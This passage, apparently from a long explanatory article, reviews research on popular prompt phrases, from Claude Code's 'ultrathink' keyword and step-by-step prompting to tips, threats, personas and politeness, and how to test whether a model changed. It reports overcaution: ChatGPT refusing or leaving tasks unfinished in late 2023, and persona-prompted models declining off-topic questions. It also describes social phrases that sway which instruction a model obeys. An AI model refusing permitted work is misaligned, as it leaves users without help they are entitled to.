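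Outdated descriptions of "ultrathink" continued to circulate. About three months after the March change, AI Productivity, a site that reviews AI tools, still told readers that the word gave them the full 31,999 tokens. It also listed medium as the current default effort for Opus 4.6, although Anthropic had restored high effort in April. If the word still did only what it had done in March, it made no difference for a reader who kept the default setting.

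The word became stronger again on 26 October 2026. According to the changelog, where Anthropic (2026) describes the change, it now runs a turn at "xhigh" effort, the level between high and max, on four recent models. Its effect over the whole period depended as much on the default as on the word:

| From | Effect of "ultrathink" in Claude Code | What a user got without it |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 or earlier | Thinking budget of 31,999 tokens | No budget, unless another keyword matched |
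| 16 January 2026 | None | 31,999 tokens |
| 4 March 2026 | High effort for one turn | Medium effort by default on Opus 4.6 |
| 26 October 2026 | Xhigh effort for one turn, where the set-up allows | Medium effort by default on Opus 5.5 |

Anthropic's *Model configuration* documentation from November 2026 describes two effects. When Claude Code recognises the word, it adds an instruction to the text that the model receives. If the user typed the word in the terminal, Claude Code can also raise the effort level. The word cannot raise effort on Amazon's Bedrock cloud service, on older models, or when it appears inside quotation marks or a file path, and an organisation's limit can also block the increase.

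The rainbow now appears only when the word can raise the effort level, a signal that few special phrases have. A programmer who sees plain letters knows before she presses Enter that something is blocking the word, and the documentation lists what to try.

Claude Code now passes "think hard" to the model as ordinary text. Anthropic says the model responds to plain requests to think more or less often, within its effort setting, so a programmer who types the phrase out of habit may get a little more thinking. But she no longer gets the 10,000 tokens that led her to form the habit.

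### When a working word becomes a superstition

Suppose this programmer starts using a different company's chatbot, whose software does not look for "ultrathink", and keeps typing it. The word now reaches the model only as ordinary text. The model might take it as a hint that she wants a careful answer, but no software raises the thinking budget or the effort. Her belief that the word unlocks extra thinking is now false.

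She had good evidence for the belief when she formed it, because Anthropic had recommended the word and anyone could find it in the code. But she mistook a feature of one program for a fact about AI models in general. She won't learn of the mistake from the new chatbot, because it shows no notice and many of its answers will be good anyway.

The same thing could happen within the same product. A user who missed the January 2026 notice could have kept believing the word worked when it had no effect. When the word started working again in March, that user would have been right again without having learned about either change.

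### "Let's think step by step"

Some phrases affect the model itself, without any program looking for them in the prompt. The most famous comes from *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* by Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022). They gave a version of GPT-3 arithmetic problems and added "Let's think step by step" where the answer would begin. After the model wrote out its reasoning, they sent the whole text back with a second prompt asking for the final number.

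Accuracy rose from 17.7 to 78.7 percent on MultiArith, a set of multi-step word problems, and from 10.4 to 40.7 percent on GSM8K, a harder set of school maths problems.

The phrase worked because each token a model produces depends on the text before it. A model that has written "12 minus 5 leaves 7" can use the 7 in its next line, while one that answers at once has no intermediate result to use. In *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, the computer scientists Ari Holtzman and Chenhao Tan explain that people use phrases like this before setting out their reasoning, so a model trained on human writing tends to continue with reasoning.

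Kojima and colleagues also tried other phrases on MultiArith. "Let's think about this logically" reached 74.5 percent and "Let's think" 57.5 percent. "Abrakadabra!" scored 15.5 percent, slightly below the result with no phrase. So the exact words mattered somewhat, but most of the gain came from getting the model to write out its working. On a test of everyday common sense, however, the step-by-step phrase lowered accuracy by about four points. The results gave people a good reason to use it for arithmetic with that model, but not for unrelated tasks such as writing a job letter.

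### "Take a deep breath"

A language model wrote the next famous phrase. In *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind showed a model a list of earlier instructions with their scores on maths problems and asked it to write better ones. They tested its suggestions, added them to the list with their scores, and repeated the process many times.

The best instruction for a Google model called PaLM 2-L was "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step." With it, the model scored 80.2 percent on GSM8K, compared with 71.8 percent with "Let's think step by step" and 34.0 percent with no instruction.

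Another result from the same study makes it doubtful that telling the model to calm down improves its answers. With a different model writing the suggestions, the search found "Break this down.", which scored 79.9 percent. On a test of 1,319 problems, that differs from the famous phrase's score by about four correct answers. The request for steps may account for nearly all of the improvement from the famous phrase.

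Combining good phrases did not reliably produce a better one. "Let's solve the problem together" scored 60.5 percent, but "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step" scored only 49.4 percent, although it seems to combine that phrase with the successful one from 2022. A user who builds a template from several recommended phrases cannot assume that their benefits add up.

The researchers also placed these instructions at the start of the model's answer, so PaLM 2-L continued from them as if it had written them. People who type "Take a deep breath" into a chat window put it in their own message instead. The study did not show that the phrase would help there or on any later model.

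### The falling value of asking for steps

Three years after the original result, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School tested requests for step-by-step reasoning on newer models. For *Prompting Science Report 2* (2025), they asked each model 198 graduate-level science questions, repeating each question 25 times under every condition, which let them separate the effect of the wording from chance.

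The effect of asking a model to work step by step depended on the type of model. Among models without built-in reasoning, it usually raised average accuracy compared with asking for a direct answer, by about 13 percentage points for Gemini 2.0 Flash but only about 4 for GPT-4o mini. It also made answers more variable, and some models occasionally missed questions they would otherwise have answered correctly. Many of these models already worked in steps when the prompt did not say how to answer, so adding the request to an ordinary prompt helped less than the comparison with direct answers suggests.

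Models with built-in reasoning gained little. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini improved by about 3 points, while Gemini 2.5 Flash dropped by about 3 points. The request also made their answers take roughly 20 to 80 percent longer.

The phrase became less useful for much the same reason as "ultrathink" did in January 2026. Holtzman and Tan describe how developers turned the discovery into a training method for models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1. Asking a model to reason before it answers is redundant if it would do so anyway.

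The models Wharton tested are now old, but newer ones have moved further in the same direction. Claude Code users cannot turn thinking off on Opus 5.5. Anthropic advises users of its Fable models to skip reminders to test or check the work, because these models verify more without being asked.

### Adapting prompts to a new model

If old phrases lose their value when the model changes, users may need to learn new ways of writing prompts. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this learning contributes, using two experiments in which 3,750 participants wrote nearly 37,000 prompts for image models.

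The researchers randomly gave each person either OpenAI's DALL-E 2 or its successor, DALL-E 3, without saying which. In one experiment, participants tried to copy a picture on the screen. In the other, they designed a logo for an imaginary organisation, such as a family brewery in Vermont. Everyone had 25 minutes to write at least ten prompts, and the best fifth earned a bonus worth twice the basic payment.

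People with DALL-E 3 produced better images in both experiments. To find out why, Jahani and colleagues took the prompts that people had written for DALL-E 2 and ran them on DALL-E 3. If $Q$ is the average quality of the images, the total gain splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{Q(\text{old prompts, new model}) - Q(\text{old prompts, old model})}_{\text{gain from the model}} + \underbrace{Q(\text{new prompts, new model}) - Q(\text{old prompts, new model})}_{\text{gain from adapting the prompts}}$$

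Here "new prompts" means those written by people who had DALL-E 3.

| Task | Share of the gain from the model | Share from adapted prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Copying an image | About 51% | About 48% |
| Designing a logo | About 93% | About 7% |

The 7 percent for logos was too small to distinguish from zero. When people copied an image, they had a fixed target and could see what was missing, so a more precise description helped. A logo has no single correct version, and the better model improved the results even with the old prompts.

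In both tasks, participants using DALL-E 3 wrote prompts about 24 percent longer than those using DALL-E 2. The share of nouns and adjectives was about the same, which suggests that the extra words were description rather than filler. In the copying task, prompts written for DALL-E 3 did no better on DALL-E 2 than prompts written for DALL-E 2, apparently because the older model could not use the extra detail. So a way of writing prompts that doesn't help on one model may help on the next. A user who gave up on detailed prompts after trying DALL-E 2 would have drawn a reasonable conclusion that soon went out of date.

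A third group used DALL-E 3 with GPT-4 rewriting their prompts. The rewriting cut the benefit of the newer model by 58 percent when people were copying an image, because it often added details that did not match the target. It made no significant difference to the logos. People in this group were trying to learn from the results of their wording without knowing that another model was changing it.

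These experiments involved pictures, and the estimate for copying is not very precise. They still show that ordinary people can adapt usefully to a model within half an hour, without knowing which model they have, when they have a clear target to compare each result with. A user who asks a chatbot for advice or a job letter rarely has such a target.

### Prompting as behavioural science

Holtzman and Tan regard prompting as a behavioural science and think researchers should take this kind of trial and error more seriously. Developers train language models rather than programming them line by line, so nobody can tell from a model's design everything it will do. One way to find out is to give it different inputs and observe its responses, as a psychologist does with people or a biologist with an unfamiliar animal.

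They distinguish prompt science from prompt engineering, in which someone searches for the best prompt for a particular model and task without trying to explain why it works. In prompt science, researchers make claims that a test could refute, such as that adding "let's think step by step" improves accuracy on maths problems. They try things to see what happens in an exploratory stage, then vary the prompt systematically to test a hypothesis in a confirming stage.

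Their example is a pair of studies of GPT-4. In the first, researchers tried many unusual tasks on an early version and reported surprising new abilities. A later study varied such tasks carefully and found that some of the abilities were narrower than they had looked. For instance, GPT-4 could decode a message in which every letter had been shifted a fixed number of places along the alphabet, but had trouble encoding one.

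Holtzman and Tan also argue that models are easier to study than people. A researcher can make a model's answers almost repeatable, run many experiments in parallel, and test the same model again with one detail changed.

Most users have none of these advantages, so the argument applies less well to them. A person in a chat app usually cannot switch off sampling or hold the system prompt fixed, and if the provider has moved the alias to a newer snapshot, she cannot go back to the old one. Jahani and colleagues reran the prompts for copying images several weeks later, so they also regenerated the original images in case the models had changed. They made ten images from each prompt to average out chance, while a user often judges a phrase by a single answer.

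Holtzman and Tan acknowledge that many people prompt without rigour, but reply that this is hardly an argument against doing it rigorously. That is a fair defence of the research, but users can explore prompts easily and mostly can't confirm what they find. They can discover a promising phrase in an afternoon, as the participants discovered that detailed prompts worked better with DALL-E 3, but a forum post about the phrase will usually contain only the discovery. A programmer with access to the API can test the phrase more easily by choosing a fixed snapshot of the model and sending the same request a hundred times with the phrase and a hundred times without.

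## Tests of popular prompt phrases

The Wharton researchers who tested step-by-step prompting also ran this kind of repeated comparison on the career sentence and seven other additions to a prompt. In *I'll pay you or I'll kill you — but will you care?*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) used the same 198 science questions from the GPQA Diamond test and 100 engineering questions from the MMLU-Pro test. Five models answered every question 25 times in each of nine conditions, giving about 335,000 answers.

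One condition used the plain question. Others added the career sentence, a promised tip of $1,000 or a trillion dollars, or a threat to punch the model, kick a puppy or report the model to HR. The rest added an email warning that the model would be shut down if it failed, or a story about a mother with cancer.

The researchers compared each of the eight additions with the plain question on five models and two tests, making 80 comparisons. Fifteen were statistically significant, which normally means that chance alone would produce so large a difference less than one time in 20. Chance would produce about four such results in 80 comparisons, so some of the 15 are probably real, but 14 of them came from Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash. No addition made a significant difference to GPT-4o or GPT-4o-mini on either test.

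### Tips and threats

By December 2023, a social media post had suggested that a chatbot gives better answers if the user offers it a tip. That winter, *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* (2024) tested the idea on GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 by ending prompts with statements ranging from "I won't tip by the way" to a promise of $1,000. The range included several amounts in between, which would have shown whether larger tips led to better answers.

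In the Wharton test, Meincke and colleagues found no meaningful benefit from offering models $1,000 or a trillion dollars. They found none from threats either, and cited Sergey Brin's remark in favour of threats as the kind of claim their results contradict. Brin may have been thinking of a model they did not test, though two of the five they tested were Google's.

Both Gemini models scored sharply lower on the engineering questions when the prompt included the shutdown email, because they engaged with the email instead of answering the question. A user who pastes a dramatic story above her request takes the same risk, since the model has to work out which part of the text is the task.

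### Emotional appeals and claims of importance

The 2023 paper that popularized the sentence "This is very important to my career" called its method EmotionPrompt. It tested 11 positive emotional phrases and reported better results when they were added to the original prompts. Other researchers soon reported gains from negative emotional phrases too, which was a reason to suspect that the emotion wasn't causing the improvement.

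Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Self-Efficacy and Performance of Large Language Models via Verbal Efficacy Stimulations*, compared encouraging, provocative and critical phrases on three older models, with six phrases of each type. An encouraging phrase might begin "Come on!", a provocative one was "Show me the right answer", and a critical one was "I'll be angry if you make more mistakes." GPT-3.5 did better on average with all three types across nine difficult tasks:

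| Prompt | Average on nine tasks | Average without the object-tracking task | Average using the best phrase for each task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 56.6% | 61.1% | |
| Encouraging | 60.0% | 63.3% | 64.6% |
| Provocative | 58.4% | 60.6% | 64.2% |
| Critical | 58.5% | 61.3% | 63.6% |

Much of the gain comes from one task, in which the model had to track seven objects as they changed places. GPT-3.5 scored 20 percent on it with the plain prompt and 41 percent with provocative phrases. Without that task, encouragement still adds about two points, but provocation and criticism add nothing.

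The last column looks more impressive because it uses whichever of the six phrases scored highest on each task, which nobody could have known beforehand. Even if all six phrases were equally good, the highest score would usually be above the average.

The career sentence did have one measurable success in the Wharton tests. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, accuracy on the science questions differed by 4 percentage points between the plain question and the version with the sentence, apparently in the sentence's favour. That is one more correct answer in every 25. The sentence made no significant difference to the other four models on the same questions. This fits the small effects reported in *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*

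The story about the mother produced the largest improvement, also with Gemini 2.0 Flash, raising its accuracy on the engineering questions by nearly 10 points. No other model gained anything comparable, so Meincke and colleagues treat the result as a quirk of that model. The prompt also told the model that it was an expert who needed money for the treatment, that its predecessor had been killed for not checking its work, and that it would earn $1 billion for completing the task fully. Any of these could have caused the gain, so a user would need to test the parts separately to find out whether the story about the mother helped.

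*Economics of Prompting AI* (2026), a discussion paper from Tilburg University, makes a more systematic case for exaggeration. It models a user who decides how important to make each task sound without knowing how that will affect the AI's effort. In the theoretical model, her best policy is to overstate every task's importance by the same factor, so that important tasks still sound more important than trivial ones. In an experiment with GPT-4o-mini on 324 maths problems, this policy gave the highest accuracy of the strategies compared.

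The Wharton tests also included GPT-4o-mini, and the career sentence made no significant difference to its results. This does not directly contradict the Tilburg finding, because the Tilburg experiment used maths problems and varied the claimed importance, while the Wharton tests added the same sentence to every science and engineering question. A user who types the career sentence above a recipe is not following the Tilburg policy either, because she makes the recipe sound as important as a job letter.

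### Why single questions seem to prove a phrase works

In the Wharton tests, the additions hardly changed average success rates but greatly changed the rates on individual questions. One addition raised a model's success rate on one question by 36 percentage points, and another lowered it by 35 points on a different question. A user who happened to ask the first question would have found the phrase very effective. Users normally see one question at a time, so they experience these swings rather than the average.

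Chance accounts for at least some of these swings. If a model gets a question right half the time, 25 attempts give only a rough estimate of its success rate. The margin of error for the difference between two such estimates is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{25} + \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{25}} \approx 0.28$$

or 28 percentage points in either direction. Suppose that 50 of the 198 science questions are of this kind and that a phrase does nothing. Two or three of them would still be expected to move by about 28 points or more, and the largest improvement would typically be a little over 30. The researchers compared eight additions on five models, so they had many more chances to find an extreme. A swing of 36 points is roughly what such a search would turn up if none of the phrases worked.

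The Wharton group's first report, *Prompting Science Report 1* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025), gives stronger evidence that wording can matter for a single question. The group began the science questions with either "Please answer the following question" or "I order you to answer the following question", and had GPT-4o answer each version 100 times. "Please" did better by 61 points on one question, and "I order" did better by 63 on another. With 100 answers per version, the margin of error on the difference is at most about 14 points, so chance in sampling cannot easily explain these results.

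These were the most extreme of 198 questions, and the differences largely cancelled out. The share of questions that GPT-4o got right in all 100 runs was the same with both openings. The experiment also did not test a meaningless change, such as an extra space, which could have changed accuracy on the same questions just as much. It therefore shows that small details of the prompt affect the model's answers to some questions, but not that politeness caused these differences.

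Meincke and colleagues could not predict which questions would benefit from which opening phrase, so a person who asks something new each time can't use the effect. A company that sends nearly the same request thousands of times a day might benefit, if it tests the phrase on that request and retests it when the model changes.

### Expert personas

Many templates start by giving the model a role, such as "You are a world-class Python developer". Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which models answered specialist questions more accurately when told to impersonate an expert. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all included role prompts in their guidance.

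The fourth Wharton report tested personas on six models, using the 198 science questions and about 300 more in science, engineering and law. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the school's online magazine, expert personas did not consistently improve accuracy, and in most cases did no better than a prompt without one. Matching the expert to the subject, such as using a physicist persona for a physics question, made little difference. Lennart Meincke, one of the researchers, said that when language models first appeared, people had assumed personas would help, "but it matters less today".

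Some personas made the answers worse. Telling the model to answer as a toddler lowered accuracy in four of the six models. A toddler persona can lead a model to leave out things it knows, whereas a physicist persona doesn't add any knowledge of physics.

Assigning a role can also make a model refuse to answer. When Gemini 2.5 Flash was told that it was an expert in one field and then asked about another, it sometimes declined, saying it was not qualified. In some cases, models refused in more than 10 of 25 attempts. Someone who keeps "You are an experienced tax adviser" in her custom instructions could be refused answers to questions about her garden, and she might think the model had become too cautious.

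Gemini 2.0 Flash was again the exception. Wharton's *Stop Telling AI Who to Be* reports that expert personas made it more accurate. The story about the mother with cancer also began by calling the model an expert, so that opening may partly explain why the story worked on the same model. Finding out would require testing the opening on its own.

### Politeness and rudeness

In 2023, Bsharat, Myrzakhan and Shen published 26 principles for writing prompts. One principle was that users had "no need to be polite with LLMs" and should get straight to the point. People have since disagreed about whether courtesy helps, hurts or makes no difference, and each side can cite an experiment.

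The best-known evidence for courtesy comes from Yin, Wang and colleagues, who concluded in 2024 that impolite prompts often led to poor performance, though excessive politeness did not guarantee better results. *Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2025) reported the opposite. GPT-4o answered 80.8 percent of the paper's multiple-choice questions correctly with very polite prompts and 84.8 percent with very rude ones.

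That experiment tested one model on 50 questions, each written in five tones, so the four-point gap amounts to two questions. Dobariya and Kumar repeated each test ten times and found the difference statistically significant. The repetition shows that GPT-4o answered those 50 questions differently in the two tones, but showing that rudeness helps with others would require a larger set of questions.

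The earlier results were also less clear than the headline suggests. As Dobariya and Kumar report them, very rude prompts reduced accuracy for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, but GPT-4 scored 76.5 percent with the rudest of eight prompts and 75.8 percent with the politest. Its best and worst scores came from two neighbouring levels in the middle. The insults also differed between the studies, as Yin and colleagues' rudest prompt called the model a scumbag, while Dobariya and Kumar's "very rude" version included "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?"

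Dobariya and Kumar (2026) repeated their test in *Mind Your Tone*, a longer paper with the same main title as the first. They put the 50 questions to GPT-4o in February 2026. The very rude prompts scored 82.6 percent and the very polite ones 82.2 percent, so the gap had shrunk from 4 points to 0.4. The score for neutral prompts had fallen from 82.2 to 80.4 percent. The name ChatGPT-4o does not identify a specific snapshot, so the model may have changed between the two tests.

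They also gave four models 570 questions from MMLU, a broad exam covering 57 subjects, and added flattering and threatening prompts. One of the threats was "Answer this question, or you will face your death." The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

| Tone | GPT-4o | GPT-5-nano | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering | 80.8 | 78.1 | 89.8 | 60.5 |
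| Very polite | 81.0 | 80.3 | 90.0 | 72.6 |
| Polite | 81.0 | 81.1 | 89.9 | 73.0 |
| Neutral | 81.3 | 82.4 | 89.4 | 70.9 |
| Rude | 81.0 | 79.8 | 90.3 | 72.5 |
| Very rude | 81.2 | 78.0 | 90.0 | 67.0 |
| Threatening | 79.3 | 71.2 | 90.7 | 64.2 |

The large effects are all negative. Threats lowered GPT-5-nano's score by 11 points, and flattery lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's by 10. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash did better with a threat, gaining 1.3 points. A user who knew this table but not which model she had would do best to ask plainly or politely.

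Dobariya and Kumar suggest that a prompt's tone may affect how much reasoning a model does, but they call this explanation speculative. They told the models to reply with a single letter and not to explain, so the results may not carry over to requests that allow a longer answer.

Two other studies point to small effects that vary by subject and language. *Does Tone Change the Answer?* (Cai, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout on six subjects. Most differences were not significant, but very rude prompts reduced accuracy in a few humanities tasks, mainly in philosophy and professional law. Tone had no significant effect on Gemini. *No Universal Courtesy* (Mehta, Saxena and Chhikara, 2026) measured the quality of responses to prompts in three languages. Polite prompts raised average quality by up to 11 percent, but not in every language or with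 every model.

### Tone, length and cost

Most of these experiments counted correct answers to exam questions. A person who asks for a job letter cares about other things, such as whether the letter sounds like her. Personas are more useful for this kind of task. A model told to answer as a compliance officer will bring up different risks from one told to answer as a sales executive, and will write in a different style. Meincke, one of the Wharton researchers, calls personas "still immensely useful" for such work, though he sees little point in them for factual questions.

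Politeness can slightly shorten an answer. Alavi, Nozari and Luangrath (2025), in *Cost Transparency of Enterprise AI Adoption*, took nearly 16,000 real prompts, had a model rewrite each polite one as non-polite and vice versa, and sent both versions to GPT-4-Turbo. Answers to the polite versions were about 14 tokens shorter, out of an average of nearly 500. When 401 people rated a sample of the answers, their quality ratings did not differ significantly between the polite and non-polite versions.

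At the price the researchers used, $12 per million tokens, a customer would save about a dollar for every 6,000 polite prompts. This could matter to a large company but not to someone writing a few prompts a day. Politeness may not save money on every model, since an earlier study of GPT-4 found that politer prompts led to longer answers.

Social phrases can have a much larger effect when a prompt contains conflicting instructions. In *Measuring Pragmatic Influence in LLM Instructions*, Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026) gave five models pairs of harmless but incompatible requests, such as summarising the benefits of renewable energy only in bullet points and only in a single paragraph. With no added phrase, the models usually attempted both. The researchers then put one of 400 short phrases before the second request. Some phrases claimed authority, while others expressed urgency or appealed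 to a good working relationship.

The models followed only the second request much more often with these phrases than with nonsense text of similar length. The ten most effective phrases succeeded in 74 to 85 percent of cases, while the ten weakest succeeded in fewer than 11 percent. Appeals to reciprocity, such as "I've been patient and understanding with you", were among the most effective types. Even the nonsense had some effect, and the Qwen models sometimes used it as a heading.

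Suppose a user asks for a letter that covers all her experience and stays under 150 words. If she puts "I've been patient and understanding with you" before the word limit, the letter may well become shorter. She could conclude that appealing to the model's sense of fairness improves its writing, when the phrase has only led the model to favor one of two conflicting instructions. She would get a more dependable result by keeping the instruction she cares about and deleting the other.

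### How testing and scoring can create an effect

A researcher who tests enough phrases will find one that seems to work. If none of them has any effect, each comparison still has a 5 percent chance of looking significant at the usual threshold. For $k$ independent comparisons, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - 0.95^k$$

which is about 34 percent for eight phrases and 87 percent for 40.

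The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of comparisons. The career sentence's result with Gemini 2.0 Flash had a p-value of 0.002, so a difference at least that large would occur in about two of 1,000 such tests if the sentence had no effect. This passes the corrected threshold for the eight additions tested on that model (0.00625) but narrowly fails the one for all 40 comparisons on the science questions (0.00125). Statistics alone cannot establish which threshold is fairer. A new test of that sentence on that model could settle the matter, because it would involve only one comparison.

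*Prompt-Hacking* (Kosch and Feger, 2026) warns about a related problem in research that uses language models to analyse data. Prompt-hacking means adjusting a prompt until the model produces the desired result, much as p-hacking means adjusting variables, data or statistical tests until a result becomes significant. The paper also coins the term PARKing, for "Prompt Adjustments to Reach Known Outcomes". Researchers can do this without being dishonest, because each adjustment can look like an ordinary improvement.

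Someone who tries 30 templates and posts the best one on a forum has done much the same thing. Her readers see one success but not the 29 templates she rejected. She could correct for this by testing the winner on new requests before recommending it.

The choice of passing mark can also create or hide an effect. In their first report, Meincke and colleagues scored the same answers in three ways, counting a question as correct if the model got it right in all 100 runs, at least 90, or at least 51. With the standard prompt, GPT-4o passed about 30, 36 and 47 percent of the questions respectively. GPT-4o-mini did significantly better with "please" than with "I order" at the lowest mark, by nearly 7 points, but not at the other two, so a researcher who reported only the lowest mark could have concluded that politeness works.

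Removing an ordinary instruction, the sentence telling GPT-4o how to format its answer, made a larger difference. The share of questions the model got right in all 100 runs fell by almost 9 percentage points, but the share it got right in at least 51 runs did not change significantly.

*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of the sensitivity to prompt wording in earlier studies came from rigid scoring. A scoring program may look for an exact string or compare the probabilities the model assigns to the answer letters. If a change in prompt wording leads the model to give the right answer in a different form, the program can mark it wrong.

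Hua and colleagues tested seven models with 12 wordings of each prompt. Under the rigid scoring method, Gemma-2's accuracy on one science test ranged from 25 to 90 percent, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 28 percentage points. The standard deviation fell to half a point when another language model judged whether each answer meant the same as the correct one. Human judges largely agreed with its scores.

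Better scoring did not remove every difference, though. People checked Gemma-2's answers to 50 of the GPQA questions and reached the same verdict for all 12 wordings on only 52 percent of them. On the rest, some wordings produced a right answer and others a wrong one. The researchers had switched off random sampling, so the changes probably came mostly from the wording. As in the Wharton tests, the average score was stable even though results on individual questions varied.

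These were paraphrases and changes of format, not pleas or threats. But when a phrase raises a model's score, it may have helped the model find the answer or only helped the scoring program recognise it. The second effect is useless to a person who reads the answers herself.

### Coding tools and newer models

Programmers use social phrases too, and a test suite is a more reliable check of the resulting code than a reader's impression. Deaconu, Gupta and colleagues (2026) based the prompts in *Do Influence Tactics Matter?* on a questionnaire about how people influence colleagues at work. The openings included praise for the model's skill, an offer of credit in the project's records, an appeal to friendship, and a warning of "very negative consequences". Five publicly downloadable models produced about 180,000 programs and repairs, with or without one of these openings.

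None of the openings produced correct programs significantly more often than a plain request. On self-contained programming puzzles, openings that applied pressure led to slightly fewer correct programs and slightly more security warnings. On real bugs from existing software projects, the openings had no significant overall effect on correctness or security, though pressure made the code longer. The choice of model mattered far more than the opening.

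Each model in that study replied once, whereas a coding agent reads files, runs commands and decides when to stop. Threats might make an agent search for longer. One collection of prompts built on this idea has more than 13,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub. It includes lines such as "if you fail, you will be replaced by a better model".

*Trust Over Fear* (WUJI, 2026), a paper by an independent researcher, tested such threats on an agent running Claude Sonnet 4. The agent attempted nine debugging tasks, each five times per condition. The threats did not significantly increase the number of steps it took or the number of faults it found. It found an average of 42 faults beyond those described in the tasks when threatened, compared with 39 without any special prompt, but a test with only five repetitions could easily miss a modest benefit.

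An alternative prompt that expressed trust in the agent did better, raising the figure to 48. But WUJI wrote that prompt and also decided which faults counted. The prompt also included a five-step debugging method, which could explain the gain by itself. Some figures from a first, smaller study are inconsistent too, since they give the trusted agent 51 hidden faults but only 33 faults in total. The experiment is a reason to doubt the popular threats, but it is only weak evidence for using the trusting prompt instead.

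The newest models in the Wharton tests, Dobariya and Kumar's tests and both coding studies came out in 2025, so none of these experiments included GPT-6, Claude Opus 5.5 or any other 2026 model. They don't show whether tips, threats, pleas, personas or rudeness change the accuracy of those models, or whether the answer depends on the reasoning effort a user selects. They also didn't test the phrases in current versions of Claude Code or Codex, where a phrase can affect many more steps over a long session.

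The older results are a reasonable guide to how new models will behave, but not proof. Some phrases affected Gemini 2.0 Flash but not GPT-4o, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did slightly better with threats that badly hurt GPT-5-nano's performance, so a new model could respond differently from all of them. Repeating the old tests may not reveal such differences, because GPT-5-nano already scored above 99 percent on Dobariya and Kumar's 50 questions in every tone, and a phrase could hardly raise that score. A useful test of a stronger model needs tasks that it still fails fairly often.

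## How to tell a real change from chance

When a model's name stays the same, users who suspect a change have to find out whether there was one, unlike people who repeat an old test on a model they know is new. Many ChatGPT users were in this position in December 2023, and some of them came up with the odd explanation that GPT-4 had become lazy in response to the December date.

### The winter break theory

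Users complained that ChatGPT was refusing tasks or leaving them unfinished. On 8 December, ChatGPT's account on X replied that OpenAI had not updated the model since 11 November and that the laziness "certainly isn't intentional" (ChatGPTapp, 2023; reproduced in Search Engine Roundtable, 2023). Someone who answered the account wondered whether language models "get seasonal depression", since a model that imitates people might do less if it knew the date. Another person already had a prompt ritual for the problem, telling ChatGPT "I don't have fingers" so that it would write everything out.

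The idea became known as the winter break hypothesis. It was somewhat plausible, because a system prompt can contain the date and a model trained on human writing could have learned that people put off work in December.

Rob Lynch used the API to test whether GPT-4 Turbo writes shorter answers when the system prompt gives a December date. He ran the same programming task repeatedly, setting the date in May for half of the runs and in December for the other half. The 477 answers for May averaged 4,298 characters and the 477 for December averaged 4,086, about 5 percent fewer. If the month made no difference, a gap that large would occur less than once in four million such tests.

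Attempts to repeat the test gave mixed results. CIO Dive reported that some users had trouble reproducing it, while TechSpot's *ChatGPT achieves the pinnacle of human intelligence, laziness, and developers are baffled* described it as independently reproduced but not conclusive. A small repeat could easily have missed a real effect because answers varied so much in length. Lynch's figures imply a standard deviation of about 630 characters, three times the difference between the months' averages. A repeat with fewer than about 140 answers per month would have had more than a one-in-five chance of finding no significant difference, even if the effect was as large as Lynch measured.

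The result is still weaker evidence for the theory than its tiny p-value suggests. Lynch used a single task, so the 954 answers show only how the date affected that task. He also compared only two months. Any small change to a prompt can alter the answers, so without comparing other months, such as May and June, nobody can tell whether the holidays played a role. Answers that were 5 percent shorter also would not explain why ChatGPT left whole tasks unfinished.

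OpenAI's statement did not rule out a more ordinary cause. The company added that "only a subset of prompts may be degraded" and that customers and employees might take a long time to notice, so the update of 11 November could have caused complaints that became loud only weeks later. On 25 January 2024, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4 Turbo to reduce cases of "laziness", according to its *New embedding models and API updates* (2024), which did not mention the time of year. Ten days later, Sam Altman said that GPT-4 "should now be much less lazy" (Nagpaul, 2024, *Sam Altman says ChatGPT ‘should now be much less lazy!’*). Users had probably noticed a real change, but the evidence that December caused it came from only one prompt.

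### What a fair comparison needs

A user who wants to know whether a chatbot has changed since last month should send it last month's prompts, word for word, in new chats with memory switched off and with the same tools and reasoning effort. She also needs last month's answers to compare with the new ones. She can't collect them later if the provider has removed the old version, so she should save a set of prompts and answers before anything seems wrong.

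She also has to send each prompt more than once, or send many different prompts, because one answer before and one after could differ by chance.

When testing for a change, people most often leave out a same-version baseline. Suppose a user sends 100 questions in March and again in June, and 12 of the answers change. To interpret that number, she needs to know how many answers change when she sends the same questions twice in one afternoon. If 11 change, she has almost no evidence that the model changed, but if only 2 do, the model or something around it has probably changed.

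Finally, whoever judges the answers should not know which version produced them. Expectations can affect ratings, as in the word-puzzle experiments, so a person who believes that a model has weakened could easily mark its answers down. She can ask a friend to remove the dates and shuffle the answers first. For code or arithmetic, an automatic test is better, provided it does not count a change of format as an error.

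### How many runs it takes

Suppose a model used to succeed on a share $p_1$ of tasks and now succeeds on a share $p_2$. With $n$ runs of each version, the standard error of the measured difference is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

Researchers usually want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real change (80 percent power) and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. The true difference must then be about 2.8 standard errors. Of these, 1.96 keep false alarms down to 5 percent, and another 0.84 raise the chance of detection from half to 80 percent. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, uses the same rule. Solving for $n$ gives

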